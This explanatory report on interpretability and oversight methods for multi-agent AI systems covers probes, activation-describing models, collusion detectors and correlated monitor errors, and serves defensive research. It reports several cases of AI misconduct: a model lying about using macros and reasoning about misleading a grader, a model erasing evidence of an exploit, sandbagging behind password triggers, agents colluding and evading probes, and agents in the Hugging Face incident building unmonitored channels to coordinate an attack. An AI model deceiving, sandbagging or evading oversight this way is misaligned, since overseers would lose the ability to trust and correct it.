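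The researchers first replace parts of the network with a substitute made of sparse directions like those above. They add the remainder back as separate "error nodes", so that the substitute gives the same output as the original on the prompt they are studying. They also hold fixed where the network attends, which makes the effect of one direction on a later one a simple product:

effect of s on t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

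Researchers start from the output and work backwards through the strongest effects, discarding the weak ones and grouping related directions. They then test the resulting graph by suppressing a direction in the original network and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to examine a fault much like agent 3's. Anthropic's auditors gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a direction for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was processing the question. Both this early result and the tool's result affected the model's answer, but the early result had more effect. The model had worked out the sum before it called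 the tool, and then relied on its own answer.

For agent 3, a graph could show whether "1 GW in operation" had any influence on the figure it wrote. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to providing the information needed for a repair, but it also takes the most work. In 2025 the Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even short prompts took hours of human effort. Each graph explains one output on one prompt. The original version of the method holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one line of a document instead of another, which may be what went wrong at step 21. When much of the effect passes through error nodes, the graph leaves that part unexplained.

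### Models that describe activations in text

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions behind a conversation, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activations. To use an oracle, an investigator writes a question with placeholder tokens, and software adds the activations v to the oracle's own activations h at those positions, scaled to the same size:

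h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Training took only 90 hours of GPU time for a 70-billion-parameter model. But oracles often guess wrong and rarely express doubt. If the ministry's developer asked "Is the model counting unbuilt projects?", the question would suggest an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case an investigator would learn as much by reading that text.

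Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe activations without needing a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description z. Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, because without this step some descriptions degenerated into garbled text. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

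These descriptions have helped researchers find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began and before anything in the question pointed to it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data.

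Anthropic now uses the method before it releases models and reports the results in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the method's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though nothing in the model's text did. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites another case, in which an early version of the same model exploited a security flaw and removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also found apparent reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the output had mentioned one.

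Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked more systematically whether the descriptions reveal when Opus 4.6 recognises a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion of a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work met the standard, and both were about designing evaluations. But in an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's output did, because the sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

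The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer's description included a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing them by other means, as they did for the rigged calculator with the attribution graph.

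Describing what is in an activation also doesn't show what caused the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from two models and tested which prompt changes removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the effects of such changes. It predicted no better with access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one led to the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

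Later improvements have not solved this problem. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, and rewarded it for true claims. Most of their scores rose, but the score for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer did not, even with further training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Two other scores, for revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written, rose early in training and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which isn't always the information an auditor needs.

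### Ten methods against five suspect models

The UK AI Security Institute tested several of these methods in a game against people who were trying to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the two underperformers. They had 160 person-hours for a round without training the models and 80 for a round with training. The institute counts ten detection methods in the study, including those that the researchers tried only after the game.

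| Evidence | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reading transcripts, special prompts, posing as different users | Failed against models that imitated a weaker model |
| Internals | Probes for deception and for underperformance, sparse autoencoders, adding noise | Deception probes identified one underperformer but also flagged honest models; the others showed promise after the game |
| Further training | One correct example of the test, examples from other tests, training against refusals | One correct example restored full performance in both underperformers but also improved some honest models |

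The blue team classified one model in five correctly in the first round and two in five in the second, fewer than would be expected from tossing a coin. It did badly in the first round mostly because it relied on the text. The deception probes gave better evidence, but the team had no good way to tell the probes' correct alarms from the false ones that the double negatives caused. The trials after the game are weaker evidence, because by then the researchers knew the answers.

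The game involved one team and a handful of models, which is too few to establish an error rate. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, or it might resist detection. Still, the game is a better guide to detecting a determined opponent than tests on lies that nobody has tried to hide.

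In another game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited known flaws in how its answers were scored. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this motive without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a direction for adding chocolate to recipes, one symptom of the motive, but none for the motive itself.

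### What grows with model size

A probe needs only slightly more computation as the model grows. A linear probe needs one weight for each number in the activation, and Alfano and colleagues' more complex probe has less than a millionth as many parameters as Beam. Larger models also seem easier to probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models and found that every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, while most had AUROCs above 90% on the largest.

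Text descriptions take much more compute, because the verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of the ministry's run would produce 64 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Training a verbalizer for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 GPUs a day and a half. Activation oracles take less compute to train, and in August 2026 the research group Transluce published work on scaling them to models with a trillion parameters.

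The unexplained remainder may be impossible to eliminate. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimates how much error would remain in each layer of a model no matter how many directions a sparse autoencoder had. According to the review of superposition, such estimates extrapolate beyond the sizes anyone has measured and do not prove that every method would hit the same limit.

Much of this work can be automated. Language models already label directions, write training examples for probes and read descriptions in bulk. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and selection, design a probe, and it did about as well as their own. Automation works best where researchers can score the result, as they can when they test a probe on labelled attacks. They have no labelled data for checking claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 believed.

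### Can people rely on these readings?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is one of Kramár's co-authors, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably reveal deception in advanced AI. The results above support much of his argument. Every method leaves part of the activation unexplained, so none can rule out a deceptive plan. Researchers can check a lie detector only on lies that they planted or can verify, and a model's own lies may look different inside the network. In the cloud company's model, the same denial registered as a lie in one role but not in another. The red team in the British game caused false alarms just by using double negatives.

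The usual reply is that a reading of activations doesn't have to be reliable alone, as long as it adds independent evidence. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of deceptive runs and a probe of activations misses 30%. Together they miss only 6% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the probe fails on every run that the monitor misses. In either case, the probe also adds its own false alarms.

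Taylor, who also led the work on the auditing game, takes this view in a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts. *Loss of Oversight* describes methods that use activations as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. It recommends using a varied set of monitors and doing more research on which of them fail together. Taylor thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of, but that flaws it isn't aware of are much harder to catch.

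Some evidence suggests that the errors are at least partly independent. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a text monitor and got a lower error rate than with either alone, and descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations revealed that it was aware of being tested in evaluations where its text showed no such awareness. But researchers often use language models to label the training data for probes. If those models share a blind spot with the text monitor, the probe may learn it too.

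The reply is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If a description of agent 3's activations mentions unbuilt projects, the staff have a reason to open the planning document, which will settle the matter, but they still have to check the figure if the description doesn't mention them.

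## Detecting problems that no single agent's record shows

The probes and text monitors described so far mostly judge one agent at a time. But a group of agents can go wrong even when every agent's record looks acceptable, either because small errors add up or because some agents coordinate without saying so. People have to combine readings from many agents and steps to catch these problems, and false alarms then become a serious obstacle.

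### Errors that add up

Suppose agent 3 reads its document correctly, but all six research agents count projects that are nearly finished, which adds 0.3 gigawatts to each region. A reviewer who checks one region might accept an error that small, but the national total would be 1.8 gigawatts too high, when the right answer is 4. Independent errors of the same size, some upward and some downward, would partly cancel and typically leave the total off by about 0.3 × √6, or 0.7 gigawatts. The agents' errors add up in full because they share a cause, such as a vague instruction from agent 1.

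Errors with a common cause also do more harm in experiments. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in the inputs to teams of agents that answered questions from several documents. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error in one agent's input.

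They also tried to predict such damage from measurements of single agents. They ran each task with and without a planted error and measured how much of the error each agent passed on. In simplified form, they predicted the effect on the final answer by multiplying these shares along each path the error could take and adding the results. If agent 3 passes on 90% of an error and agent 8 passes on half of what it receives, 45% of the error reaches the report. The predicted effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a model that related the planted error directly to the final answer. In an exploratory test, the method found a disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose own behaviour had changed most.

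How much errors grow depends largely on whether anyone checks them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work before combining it. The ministry's agent 8 combines figures without checking them. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), this is typical, because agents tend to accept each other's output as a valid premise. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models make the problem worse because they agree with each other almost completely and correct very little.

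Errors don't always grow, though. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three agents revise an answer in turn. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

### Agents that coordinate without saying so

Agents can also work together to steer a result and hide that they are doing so, which researchers call secret collusion. For example, one stock analyst praises a company while another raises doubts about its competitors. Each argument is defensible, so only someone who knows that the two analysts coordinated would see the problem.

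*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) counts a group of agents as colluding if its members have communicated, even indirectly, and each takes an action that the operator considers harmful. This definition doesn't require intent. The paper cites the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents built unmonitored channels to each other and used them to coordinate the attack.

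Monitors that examine each agent separately can miss problems spread across several agents. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defenders knew which copies belonged together.

### Ten bad steps in a million

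A team of 1,000 agents that take 1,000 steps each produces a million steps. Suppose ten of them are bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector wrongly flags one good step in a thousand, but only about one alarm in 112 is correct. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than four working weeks to check them all.

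An alarm could instead count only if a second, independent detector of equal quality flags the same step. Both detectors would catch a bad step with probability 0.9 × 0.9, leaving about 8 true alarms, and both would wrongly flag a good step with probability 0.001 × 0.001, leaving about 1 false alarm. Compared with using one detector, the staff would lose about one true alarm and avoid nearly a thousand false ones.

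This calculation depends on independence. If the detectors always err together, the second one flags exactly what the first one flagged, and the staff are back to 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If two readers err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

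P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies the formula to the million steps and assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| Detectors | Correlation of errors | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 9 | 1,000 |
| Two | 0 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Two | 0.01 | 8.1 | 11 |
| Two | 0.25 | 8.3 | 251 |
| Two | 1 | 9 | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 produces eleven times as many false alarms as independence. Real correlations can be much higher. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' text answers and 0.28 between probes on their activations. Two probes both accepted a false statement less often than two text answers did, but only because each probe was more accurate. Both correlations are between readings of the same kind, and a probe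 and a text monitor may be more independent of each other.

Using models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. For one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by pairing different model families. In the example above, that would still leave about 260 false alarms. A different kind of AI judge may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of judges built for making decisions. A better second reading for the ministry would use different evidence, such as the original planning document.

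Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The staff could ask two monitors whether region 2 has more than 3 gigawatts in operation, and ask separately whether it has 3 or less. If both monitors say yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both monitors answer both questions wrong, the method misses the error, because each monitor's answers are still consistent.

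### Treating each agent's probe as a sensor

Rose and colleagues introduced HELIOS, a framework for detecting collusion from the activations of a whole group, and a benchmark called NARCBench. A linear probe gives each agent a score for how much its activations resemble a colluder's. The monitor then has to decide from all the scores whether some unknown group is colluding. A standard approach in statistics is to find the group that best explains the scores and compare that explanation with the one in which nobody colludes:

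Λ = max over groups G of p(scores | G colludes) / p(scores | nobody colludes)

The monitor raises an alarm when the ratio Λ is large enough. Rose and colleagues tested five ways of combining the evidence. The two simplest can be derived from Λ if the scores are independent and normally distributed, but real scores generally are not.

| Method | What it computes for four agents |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score |
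| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier's verdict from the scores' average, variance, range and split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier's verdict from all the agents' activations, arranged in order of score |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between the agents' activations |

Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0. Peak Suspicion is the highest score, 2.0. Deception Split is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two, which is 1.9 − 0.1, or 1.8. If the second agent scored only 0.4, Peak Suspicion would still be 2.0, but Deception Split would fall to 1.1. Deception Split is therefore better suited to finding a pair, but it assumes that the monitor knows how many agents are colluding. Rose and colleagues know of no single test that is best for every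 group size and signal strength.

The probes were trained on committee discussions in which two of the four agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option. They were then tested, without retraining, on six other kinds of teamwork, such as code review and news writing, and on a card game in which one agent secretly passed information to another through ordinary table talk. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance.

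| Model | Other teamwork, best method | Other teamwork, worst method | Card game, best method | Card game, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 (Asymmetry Probe) | 73 (Activation Alignment) | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 (Deception Split) | 48 (Activation Alignment) | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 86 (Asymmetry Probe) | 58 (Activation Alignment) | 100 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72 (Activation Alignment) | 56 (Peak Suspicion) | 99 | 40 |

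These results are impressive for probes trained only on committees, but an operator would have to choose a method before seeing how each one performed. In the teamwork tasks, Activation Alignment was the worst method for three models and the best for the fourth. GPT-OSS-20B's teamwork scores also cover only three of the six tasks, because the model produced no usable collusion in the others.

A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in the teamwork tasks when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. That figure is rough, because with 36 honest runs, a single false alarm is a rate of 2.8%. Collusion in the teamwork tasks was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents, as many as the ministry has, and two colluders, the best method's AUROC was 64% and Peak Suspicion's was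 51%. In the card game, all five methods still scored close to 100%.

The card game was meant to defeat monitors that read text. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs when given examples from the committee discussions, and all 20 when given examples of similar card games, with no false alarms in either case. So the text did contain evidence of collusion, but the monitor missed some of it without closely matched examples.

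### Coordination that nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that had not been told to collude. In this setting, taken from Shi and colleagues, two agents review each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough of it to check. Agents approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. They mentioned coordinating in only 2 of those rounds, counting both their written justifications and their later reflections.

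Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 73% and Activation Alignment 64%, while the other three methods performed at chance. Rose and colleagues are unsure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement, so it isn't clear what a perfect detector should have found. In a second test, loosely modelled on the Hugging Face breach, the AUROCs ranged from 55% to 74%, but only four agents in 1,152 runs showed the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

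Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it scored 50%. A word-counting classifier scored 89%, because the agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly. Probes trained on instructed collusion may therefore miss other kinds, including some that a person reading the episodes would notice.

### Did the probes detect the instruction or the decision?

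In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman pointed out that in the earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent decided to follow it.

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews that includes refusers, agents that get the same instruction as colluders plus a sentence stating that they have decided not to go along. A probe built with NARCBench's method failed to separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 46%. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

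A new probe, trained with refusers as honest examples, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 100% and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But it could have been detecting the extra sentence. To find out, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from each agent's context and scored the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 61%, though only to between 75% and 80% in the code reviews and with two other models. Part of the drop may have come from giving the probe contexts unlike any in its training data.

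As another control, Mohsin and Rahman scored each discussion before the vote. NARCBench scores its committees afterwards, when the outcome is visible. A rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 99% after the vote and detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman also checked whether probes beat text monitors only because the text monitors interpreted the discussions poorly. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts, so identifying those positions more accurately would not have let text monitors match the probes.

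Some of the signal survived these controls. Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the decision was theirs, then trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. All the agents had the same prompt, so the probe could not rely on the instruction. It still distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 73% after the instruction was gone from the context. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. The worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private.

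They also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. But at the threshold set on the earlier data, it flagged every run with the planted goal and 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the runs with the planted goal. Either probe might also have picked up some other trace of the training, since the model learned the goal from colluders' replies.

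Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, and only partly detect its decision to act. They did not test this interpretation directly. One person wrote all the scenarios, and the agents ran on models with at most 32 billion parameters.

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful because an instruction might reach an agent through a web page or a hacked account, where the ministry's operator would not see it. If the operator wrote every prompt, it can search them for such an instruction without a probe. Agents may also try to hide from the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was watching their internal state, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

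The false-alarm calculation applies to groups as well as steps. If 100 of 100,000 runs involved collusion, the best version of the probe trained on free choices would catch 45 of them and raise 999 false alarms. An investigator would have to examine about 23 flagged runs to find one real case.

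## From evidence to a repair that holds

An investigator with 23 flagged runs has to read each one, decide whether anything went wrong, and choose what to change. Studies suggest that people doing this work often miss errors even when the record contains them. A repair based on a misreading can leave the fault in place.

### How people read an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its display lists the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The paper reports three studies with twelve people in each.

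In the first study, participants gave the system three tasks and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, participants and the system together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

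The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a specification summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that spells out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with this interface, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the rise in confidence is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again.

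People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Agent 3's process also looks reasonable. It opened an official plan, found a figure for its region and saved it. A flowchart of these steps would leave out the detail that contains the error.

A diagram of the process can still help. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into graphs of operations and the data passed between them. Their 20 participants understood the runs better and detected more errors with the graph than in a prompt-only condition. This doesn't contradict the poor result for flowcharts in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of summaries. Participants in the graph study also succeeded mainly when they checked several kinds of evidence against one another, so the graph probably helped by leading them to that evidence.

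Experienced developers take shortcuts as well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who supervise coding agents, 12 of them at one company. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They did much of their oversight before the agent started, when they configured it or planned the work with it.

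People in different jobs want to see different things. Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 people at one company who had built multi-agent systems (*So There's a Catch-22 Here*, 2026). Some argued that developers need to see the inner workings to find bugs, while summaries serve users better. One wanted logs that let people follow the agents' communication step by step, and others wanted users to learn what a system cannot do.

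These findings suggest a display that begins with what the user asked for and puts the agents' activity one click away. For the ministry, it might look like this:

| Reader | Shown first | Available on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Each regional figure with its status, date and source; the agents' assumptions; anything they looked for and did not find | The passage behind a figure, and the step that read it |
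| Operator's engineer | The path of each figure from document to report, with any alarms | Full inputs, outputs, tool calls and available reasoning for every step |

The official's display would list region 2 as "6 GW, status not stated". That gives the official a specific thing to check, which a list of 64 completed steps does not. If the display also reports that a test passed, it should show what the test covered, because an automatic check that every region has a figure would pass here even though the status is missing.

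### Repairs from instructions to weights

Once the staff know what went wrong, they can change the system at several depths. The table lists the repairs, starting with the one that takes the least effort, and gives the layer of state people need to see for each: outer (what passes between agents), middle (written reasoning) or inner (activations).

| What to change | Example | State that people need to see | Who can do it |
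|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Tell the agents to count only projects in operation | Outer and middle: the agent's full input and its reasoning | Operator |
| A permission | Require approval before an agent writes to the shared file | Outer: tool calls, and who can use which tool | Operator |
| A hand-off | Require a status, date and source with every figure | Outer: what one agent sent and what the next received | Operator |
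| A stored memory | Correct "6 GW" wherever an agent saved it | Outer: every store, with who wrote and read each entry | Operator |
| The training data | Remove examples that reward counting plans as finished projects | Middle, and sometimes inner: reasoning and scores from many training runs | Developer |
| The weights | Retrain the current model or withdraw it | Inner, plus behaviour: the model before and after the change | Developer |

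The right instruction depends on whether agent 3 misunderstood what to count or overlooked the words "1 GW in operation", and its written reasoning may show which. If it overlooked them, requiring a status for every figure in the hand-off would be better than clarifying the definition, because agent 3 would have to look for the status and agent 8 could see if it was missing.

Requiring a person to approve each write does not depend on this diagnosis, but that person has to notice the bad figure. For stored memories, staff need a record of which agents have read each entry, because correcting the file does not correct the notes of an agent that has already copied the figure.

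Reviewers may not need to write instructions from scratch. Wu and colleagues also asked participants to complete a related task by adapting either the earlier prompt or the graph of the finished run. The two approaches did not differ significantly in success, time or difficulty. Participants tended to prefer the graph for small changes.

A new instruction affects one system, while retraining affects every system that uses the model, including those that worked well before. This is a reason to try narrower repairs first, but they protect only the systems where someone has applied them. A fault that keeps appearing under different instructions and in different systems probably comes from training.

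### Repairing a "toxic persona"

Emergent misalignment is a fault of this deeper kind. A developer trains a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect health advice, and the model begins to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. They found a direction that had become more active and called it the "toxic persona" feature.

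They then mixed incorrect code or health examples into the training data in different proportions. The feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, so developers might be able to use it to spot suspicious training sets. Brief retraining on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the damage, and the feature's activity followed the misalignment scores throughout.

The retraining did not use the feature, and a developer who knew nothing about it could have tried the same harmless examples. The internal evidence added an explanation of why the effects of narrow training had spread so widely, a possible early warning, and a second measure of whether the repair had worked.

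Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested more directly whether such features cause the behaviour. They changed the strength of single features in four open-weight models while the models ran. This made well-behaved models misbehave at rates of up to 62%, and brought misaligned models' rates of misbehaviour almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated the features, and found many stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm.

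If models learn these personas from ordinary web text, a few hundred examples probably weaken the feature without removing it. Later training on bad data might strengthen it again, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement after each round of training.

### Testing a repair

The first test of a repair is to replay the failed case. One clean replay is weak evidence, because agents often succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. If a fault appears in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n unrepaired runs in a row are all clean is

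(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the number of clean runs needed to bring this chance below 5%.

| How often the fault appeared | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% of runs | 3 |
| 30% of runs | 9 |
| 10% of runs | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 299 |

Verifying the repair of a rare fault by repetition therefore takes many runs. It takes less work to replay from just before the faulty step, or to find conditions that make the fault more common and test the repair under those.

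The next tests should use similar cases that nobody used to design the repair. The ministry's new instruction might work for the word "approved" and fail for "consented" or "under construction". The test set should also include questions for which the old behaviour was right. If an official asks how much storage the government has approved in region 2, the correct answer is 6 gigawatts, and the repair has introduced a new fault if the agent now answers 1.

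A fault can also stop showing without being fixed. Agent 3 might learn to write "in operation" beside every figure without checking the document, because the hand-off rule requires a status. A monitor that looks only for the label would report success. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and training against a monitor can teach a model to hide a fault from that monitor. The best protection is to hold back some evidence, such as a set of source documents or a separate monitor, and use it only to judge the finished repair.

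The people who reported the problem also need to hear the result. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the course used this feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors disliked not knowing whether their corrections mattered. The researchers made six changes to the interface. Some eased other complaints, such as repetitive work, but the tutors still didn't know whether their corrections mattered. The researchers conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's correction and the system's behaviour.

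### The ministry corrects its report

A ministry official opens the report and sees a total of 9 gigawatts, the six regional figures behind it, and a missing status for region 2. The official detects the error by comparing the regional figures with official statistics, which give region 2 only 1 gigawatt.

The operator's engineer finds the source by following region 2's figure back to step 21. The full input does not specify whether approved projects count, so agent 3 may have misunderstood the question or overlooked the words about projects in operation.

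To find out, the engineer replays step 21 ten times as it was and ten times with one added sentence, "Count only storage in operation." If agent 3 writes "6 GW" in seven of the original replays and in none of the changed ones, the vague instruction is at least part of the cause, and the ministry doesn't need a different model.

The engineer changes region 2's entry in the shared file to 1 gigawatt and the total to 4. Agent 1 must now define what to count whenever it assigns a region, every figure must have a status and a source, and agent 8 must not add figures with different statuses. The engineer also searches the agents' memories for copies of the old figure.

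To verify these changes, the engineer reruns the whole system, which reports 4 gigawatts. The engineer then runs the agents on 30 planning documents they have not processed before, some with different wording and a few with questions about approved capacity, and compares each answer, including its status, with the document itself. If all 30 are right, the fault is unlikely to affect more than about a tenth of similar documents, but it could still affect one in a hundred, so the operator keeps checking a few figures against their sources each month. The operator also tells the official what caused the error and what has changed.

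### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face followed the same steps, but with far more evidence and much higher stakes. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

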